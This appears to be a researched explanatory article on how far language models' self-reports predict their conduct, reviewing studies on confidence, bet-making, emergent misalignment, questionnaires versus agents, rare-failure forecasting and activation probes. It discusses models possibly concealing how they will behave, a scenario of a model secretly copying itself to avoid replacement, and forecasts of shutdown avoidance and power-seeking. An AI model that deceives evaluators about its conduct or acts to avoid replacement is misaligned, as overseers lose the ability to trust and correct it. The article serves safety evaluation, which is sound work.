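A model decides whether to cave by processing a single conversation. Its rate of caving on chemistry questions describes many conversations, and it can behave as it does without storing that rate. When someone asks for the rate, the model has to construct an answer from other information.

If this explanation is right, models should be better at reporting on a single response than on a rate, and skill at the first shouldn't transfer to the second. Consistent with this, Blandfort and Pawar's attempt to train Llama on features of its next response barely changed the model's estimates across situations. In the steering experiments, some directions changed self-descriptions and others changed play in a card game. Those results also fit, although the self-descriptions weren't estimates of the behaviour.

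Pushback may be the clearest example. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models more often kept the answers they were more confident in. On a scale from −1 (always the reverse) to +1 (always), GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. In the latitude experiment, Gemma also changed its answer less often when it was more confident. Many models therefore contain information relevant to whether they will give in on a particular question. Yet some of Blandfort and Pawar's models rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most. The studies tested different models, so the comparison is loose, but we would expect this result if models don't combine their confidence on individual questions when they estimate a rate for a whole subject.

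*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) rules out the broadest form of the missing-rate explanation, which would imply that what a model says about itself never has much to do with what it does. The study tested whether models use their confidence when they decide whether to answer. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In a separate step, each model saw its answer and rated its confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

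The models abstained more when their earlier confidence was low. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as the effects of the other explanations the researchers tested. The confidence the models stated in words helped predict abstention even after accounting for the probabilities of their answers, although it was a less accurate guide than those probabilities to whether an answer was right.

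To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma toward higher or lower confidence. It abstained less when steered toward higher confidence and more when steered toward lower. This is weaker evidence of a causal effect than it seems, because they built the steering direction from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to abstaining. Such a direction would be expected to change abstention even if it had little to do with confidence. A further analysis attributed most of the effect to confidence moving from the abstain option to the real answers, rather than to a change in how the model used its confidence.

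In this setting, a model's stated confidence and its conduct are at least partly connected. But the confidence concerns a single answer to a question in front of the model. The result therefore limits the missing-rate explanation to frequencies across many situations.

Models can act against their own estimates even when the estimates concern single events. Pal and colleagues asked models for the probability of future events and then had them bet on those events at market odds. Each model bet on the side its own estimate favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. The bets weren't random, because models mostly chose the same side under two different payoff rules. Deference to the market odds doesn't explain the mismatch either. If a model thinks an event is 70% likely and the market odds imply 50%, moving part of the way towards 50% still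 gives it reason to bet on the event.

Betting requires the model to compare its probability with a price, while abstaining only requires it to judge an answer. That may be why the link held for abstaining but often failed for betting. The bets also concerned outside events, so a gap between what a model says and does isn't specific to questions about itself.

### Knowing and misreporting

A model might have accurate information about its conduct and still give an estimate that doesn't match it, either to achieve something or because training taught it a standard reply. If so, questions that don't require an admission should reveal how often the conduct occurs, and estimates should be more accurate on subjects where there is nothing to hide.

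The list experiment asked such questions and revealed nothing. Models also make bad estimates on harmless subjects, where they have no obvious reason to conceal anything. Before training, DeepSeek V4 Flash was poor at predicting how often it would answer yes to short questions, and Gemini overestimated its Pictionary score.

Some results do fit misreporting. Models identified their riskier situations better when choosing between two than when stating a rate. Llama 4 Maverick gave useful answers to casually worded questions but only zeros when asked directly. Both results could occur without deliberate concealment. Comparing two situations may be easier than putting a number on one, and a trained phrase such as "I would not" can block an accurate answer.

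Models can also contain more information than they report even when the subject isn't sensitive. In the abstention study, the researchers decoded the model's internal activations just before it answered and concluded that both its stated confidence and the probabilities of its answers reflected only part of the information there. The questions were trivia, so a gap between a model's internal state and its report is not in itself a sign of deception.

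None of this rules out the possibility that a model is hiding how it will behave, however it is asked, because its answers would look like those of a model that has no information about its future behavior. Distinguishing the two would require evidence from inside the model.

### Poor updating about everything

Some movements in the wrong direction may have nothing to do with the model making predictions about itself. In the diabetes experiment described earlier, a model's second probability typically differed from the one Bayes' rule gives by about 24 points for Llama, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures follow from the results Pal and colleagues report for each model, but their abstract gives a maximum average gap of 30 points.

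Cho and Koshiyama found a similar problem in newer models. They gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, series of items in which the evidence for an outcome grew stronger or weaker step by step. In English, the models' estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the comparisons. But replacing a single sentence of bad news with good news raised GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by about 26. The models seem to react strongly to a piece of evidence but much less reliably to the amount of evidence.

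A self-estimate that moves against the evidence could therefore be an ordinary updating error. The attachment to a visible answer is different, because it disappeared when the researchers attributed the same answer to another model. For most of the other failures, such as GPT-4.1's steady estimates after failed contracts, no one has tested whether the error persists when the same record is attributed to another model.

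### What fits what

A dash means that the explanation predicts nothing either way.

| Result | Stock picture | Own words | Flattering training | Missing rate | Misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" predicts conduct no better than the generic question | Fits | – | – | Fits | Fits only if the model conceals what it knows |
| Estimates about "you" are more flattering | Fits if the text includes assistants' self-descriptions | – | Fits | – | Fits |
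| The list experiment reveals nothing | Fits | – | – | Fits | Counts against |
| Some recent models understate their abilities or knowledge | Fits, if the picture is outdated | – | Counts against, unless modesty is rewarded | – | – |
| A visible answer raises confidence, but not if credited to another model | – | Fits | – | – | – |
| Confidence doesn't rise over neutral follow-ups | – | Counts weakly against | – | – | – |
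| Bets rise on both sides of a debate | – | Fits, but so does advocacy | – | – | – |
| Stated confidence predicts abstention | – | – | – | Limits it to rates | – |
| Trained models predict their next answer better than a rival does | Counts against, for these models | – | – | Fits | – |

For estimates of conduct, the main open question is whether the stock picture or flattering training explains the errors. Both predict low, uniform estimates of harm, and both can explain why a model gives a lower estimate when asked about "you" than about AI agents in general. Either could also occur alongside a missing rate, because a model that doesn't know how often it does something must base its estimate on something else. Misreporting has the least support of the five as a general explanation, but asking the model questions isn't enough to rule it out.

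For models' forecasts of their own success, the own-words explanation has the best controlled experiment, but that experiment tests attachment to a single factual answer. In longer work, nobody has yet separated that attachment from three other causes of high forecasts: arguing for a side, mistaking plausible work for correct work, and updating badly on evidence of any kind.

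## How much should a self-report count when a model is judged safe?

A developer doesn't need to fully understand why a model's self-reports go wrong to decide whether to release it. The decision depends on how much an answer such as "I would not" should change the developer's mind.

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of getting an answer from an unsafe model divided by the probability of getting it from a safe one. A ratio of 1 means the answer is worthless as evidence, because safe and unsafe models give it equally often. The developer multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio:

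odds after the answer = odds before · P(answer | unsafe) / P(answer | safe).

### One denial, with invented numbers

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model misbehaves at a worrying rate. When asked, safe models say "I would not" 98% of the time, and unsafe models say it 95% of the time. All three numbers are invented. Here is what would happen with 1,000 such models:

| | Says "I would not" | Admits that it might | Total |
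|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Unsafe models | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Share that is unsafe | 9.7% | 22% | 10% |

A denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, so it lowers the developer's 10% estimate to about 9.7%. An admission has a ratio of 2.5 and raises the 10% to about 22%.

A denial is much weaker evidence than an admission because nearly every model denies misconduct, whether or not it is safe. Admissions are rare, but unsafe models make them two and a half times as often as safe ones. For a denial to lower the probability that a model is unsafe from 10% to 1%, unsafe models would have to admit their misconduct about 91% of the time.

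Most admissions in this example are still false alarms (18 out of 23). That is tolerable if an admission only leads to more testing.

Asking again doesn't help much. Ten independent denials would lower the 10% to about 7.5%, but a model with a stock answer will repeat it, so ten denials may provide little more evidence than one.

### Why the ratio isn't fixed

The real likelihood ratio of a self-report can be anywhere from useless to excellent. On PropensityBench, all twelve of Blandfort and Pawar's model entries denied that they would use the forbidden tool, so the denials had a ratio of 1 and could not help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

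Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found both extremes among fine-tuned copies of a single base model, Qwen 2.5 32B. They trained the copies on six kinds of bad examples, all of which made the model broadly harmful. They then showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled more.

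The copies trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. The copies trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned description. Yet the security and legal copies were among the most harmful of the six. In ten attempts at each test question, the security copy gave at least one harmful reply to 97% of the questions, and the legal copy did so for 92%.

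The insecure-code copy also usually failed to recognise its own harmful replies. Weckauff and colleagues showed it one of its replies next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. It picked its own reply 97% of the time if that reply was fairly harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was harmful.

Asking the copies to rate themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned) worked somewhat better. Those that had always chosen the aligned description rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. A developer who compared these ratings before and after training would have noticed a change in all six.

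The ratio also depends on context, because both of its probabilities are for answers to a particular input. Suppose a prompt encourages admissions, so that unsafe models deny only 60% of the time while safe models still deny 98% of the time. A denial would then lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 6.4%. If another prompt describes the assistant as scrupulously safe and every model denies, a denial in the same words provides no evidence of safety.

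A self-estimate that can change with context has no single likelihood ratio. When someone quotes a model's denial without the full input, readers can't tell how much weight to give it.

### What 300 clean trials add

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. A developer who sees no misbehaviour in those trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n trials without misbehaviour give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate.

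Suppose that an unsafe model misbehaves in at least 1% of trials and a safe one practically never does. An unsafe model would then have at most a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 trials without misbehaving, so a clean result would lower the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 0.5% or less. The denial in the invented example would lower that estimate about as much as three clean trials.

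The 1% bound is still loose for a widely used model, since it allows up to 10,000 failures in a million conversations. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running one scenario 300 times tests only that scenario, while running 300 scenarios once each can miss a failure that appears only on some runs. Every model Weckauff and colleagues tested gave harmful replies to more questions in ten attempts than in one. A bound from customer-service tests does not apply when the model has access to a company's servers, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in real use.

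### Do answers about hypothetical cases carry over to agents?

A developer who can't stage a situation might describe it to the model and ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers are a poor guide to how agents behave.

They identify two assumptions behind safety questionnaires. The first is that a model's answers match its behaviour once it runs inside a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information, stores its memory and carries out its commands. The second is that its behaviour in some situations generalises to the others it will meet. Their paper concentrates on the scaffold.

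They illustrate the problem with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a few sentences saying that it will be retired tomorrow, that its successor has had more safety training and that it could secretly copy itself. It then has to say whether it will. In the agent version, the model receives lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip and a cheerful email about a new release. Nobody points out that the email matters to the model, or that it could copy itself.

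Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe four differences between the two settings:

- The agent's input is long and cluttered, and the agent has to work out which facts matter.
- It can combine many commands instead of choosing from a few listed answers, and steps that look harmless alone can add up to harm.
- It acts over many rounds and adapts to the results.
- The scaffold changes how the model processes information, for example by prompting it to plan or by retrieving its earlier notes.

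The model could still answer accurately despite these differences by predicting what it would do as an agent, but it would have to know this and report it truthfully. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that it would know, since a model's pretraining text can't contain records of its own behaviour, and later training gives it little reason to learn to predict that behaviour. A short description also fits many situations, so an accurate answer would have to average over all of them, including the rare ones where the worst harm occurs. Even a model that knew what it would do might flatter the person asking, deceive them, or play a character who doesn't know.

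Some of the evidence they cite is about conduct. In several studies, models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. In another, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Other evidence is about task success. For example, one scaffold raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that scaffolds change what a model can do, but it doesn't show whether the model will behave well.

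Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary. The chat comparisons have a further weakness because refusing a request isn't a forecast. A model could refuse in chat and still correctly predict that it would comply as an agent.

Blandfort and Pawar tested such forecasts directly. When the models had only a description, their self-estimates correlated at +0.01 with how often they broke airline policy and +0.08 with how often they handed the customer over to a human. This supports the critique, although the airline tests had few conditions. But the exam-answer pushback test had no scaffold, and the correlation there was also only +0.03. A scaffold may make self-prediction harder, but models predict their own behavior badly even without one.

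### The case for asking anyway

Vaugrante and colleagues are more optimistic, because their GPT-4.1 models' self-ratings tracked how harmful the models were. They suggest that developers ask a model about itself during and after fine-tuning, to supplement behavioural tests. They don't consider self-reports sufficient for oversight, since a deceptive model could misreport.

Some of their results can help developers choose which questions to ask. The options a model preferred in hypothetical scenarios tracked its harmfulness better (rank correlation 0.90) than its self-ratings did (0.79). The self-ratings also varied with the format of the question. The models trained on wrong trivia answers rated themselves as highly harmful when they had to choose between two words, but gave their lowest ratings when they had to state a number.

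This evidence covers chat replies to provocative prompts, from models that researchers had deliberately made harmful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument is about agents, and they accept that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat, so the two positions are compatible. Self-reports can reveal a large change in how a model behaves in chat, but neither side has shown that they reveal how an agent will behave.

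Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would accept a questionnaire for agents if someone showed that it worked. They propose testing whether it identifies models known to misbehave. Weckauff and colleagues in effect did this for chat, and the question with two descriptions identified three of six harmful models. If those six were typical of unsafe models, and safe models always chose the aligned description, choosing it would lower the developer's estimate of the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 5%. That is a larger reduction than the invented denial gives, but a much smaller one than 300 clean trials give.

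Self-reports are easy to collect after every round of training, so developers can use them as a warning of misconduct, but a report of no misconduct is not enough to judge a model safe. The warning would stop working if developers trained the model until it no longer reported any misconduct, because it would then report none whether or not they had fixed the problem.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

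Direct tests can show more than how often a model fails. When a model refuses a dangerous request, developers can also measure how close it came to complying.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They measured how the highest probabilities grew as they added prompts, and used that growth to predict failures in sets of prompts up to a thousand times larger than the ones they tested.

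Let p be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The researchers convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest-scoring prompts:

log(1/n) = a · ψ + b.

Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger n. In practice, each tenfold increase in n shrinks −log p by the same factor.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 4.5 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last prompt would produce a failure about once in 2,400 attempts, although sampling one reply to each of the 1,000 tested prompts would almost certainly have shown no failures.

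Small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 63%.

For misuse, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model's output probabilities. For misaligned actions, they varied the model's instructions and gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The table compares the average error of their forecasts with that of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

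| What they forecast | Their method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 powers of ten | 2.4 powers of ten |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 5 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| The same, when no tested instructions had made that answer more likely than not | 14 percentage points | 18 percentage points |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The forecasts were more accurate when the researchers extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, with 86% falling within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and for the harmful sentence their method produced these in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

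The last row of the table is the most relevant to a developer, who mainly needs a forecast when tests have shown no failures. The paper's method has a smaller advantage in that row than in the comparison of 5 and 12 points in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the paper.

The method assumes that real prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users do something new or attackers adapt. The part on misaligned actions is also a questionnaire, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's critique applies to it. That part forecasts which answer a model would choose rather than what an agent would do. The tests used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which newer models have long since replaced.

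### Reading the model instead of asking it

Developers with access to a model's internals can also try to predict a reply before the model starts writing it. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) does this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Despite the paper's title, this method doesn't require a self-report from the model.

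The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B many prompts and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt, in layer 18 of 32. They then trained a probe to predict the model's subsequent behavior from these activations. Using separate examples, they set a confidence threshold above which the probe was right at least 90% of the time. Below the threshold, the probe made no prediction.

| Behaviour | Share of cases in which the probe made a prediction |
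|---|---|
| Refusing or complying, with malicious and harmless requests | 83% |
| Answering or declining, with questions that may have no answer | 15% and 44% on two sets of questions |
| Breaking a required data format | at least 8% on two sets of questions, none on the third |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | about 4% |

When the probe did predict whether the model would refuse or decline, it was right more than 90% of the time. For the data format, its accuracy was at least 84%. Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough.

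The probes predicted how the model would behave better than whether it would succeed. They failed to identify which multiple-choice questions the model would get wrong, and Ashok and May attribute this to the model itself lacking the right answer.

The instructions told the model to refuse malicious requests, so a probe that recognised such requests could predict most refusals without detecting anything particular to this model. This makes the 83% less impressive. The accuracy threshold also holds only for prompts similar to those used to set it, and the probes did worse when replies were longer. An agent breaking a rule after forty messages differs from these tests much more than a single refusal does.

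If a preliminary analysis by Weckauff and colleagues holds up, a developer could still use a model's activations to detect harmful behaviour when the model describes itself as aligned. They found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment in their models' activations were nearly at right angles. Classifiers trained on one model's activations also worked on the others.

### When asking is the only option

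Sometimes a developer can't stage the situation or read the model's activations. A few rules make the answers more useful:

1. Ask about AI agents in general as well. Answers about "you" are more flattering and no more accurate overall. Blandfort and Pawar recommend showing the exact test material with the generic question, or using measured results from a similar model if there are any. The generic question isn't always better, though. On PropensityBench it had a correlation of +0.43 with measured behaviour, compared with +0.06 for the question about "you", but on breaking airline policy the figures were −0.09 and +0.11.

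2. Vary the context. Ask with the instructions and documents the model will have in use, then change the wording, the persona and the order of the options. If the estimates run from 2% to 40%, report that range instead of its average. Agreement between versions isn't proof of accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong zero every time. A prompt that lowers every estimate, like the bug-finding one, doesn't necessarily make them more useful.

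3. Ask before the act, in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the answer and the act can't influence each other. For forecasts of success, it can be worth asking again at the end, since the web research agents' final confidence scores were their most informative.

4. Check the answers against measured rates. If a developer has 40 situations and can afford to stage 10, those 10 will show whether the estimates are too low and whether they put the riskier situations first. Estimates that are too low but in the right order can help decide what to test next. If they are in no useful order, the developer should ignore the other 30 as well. The check needs repeating after any further training.
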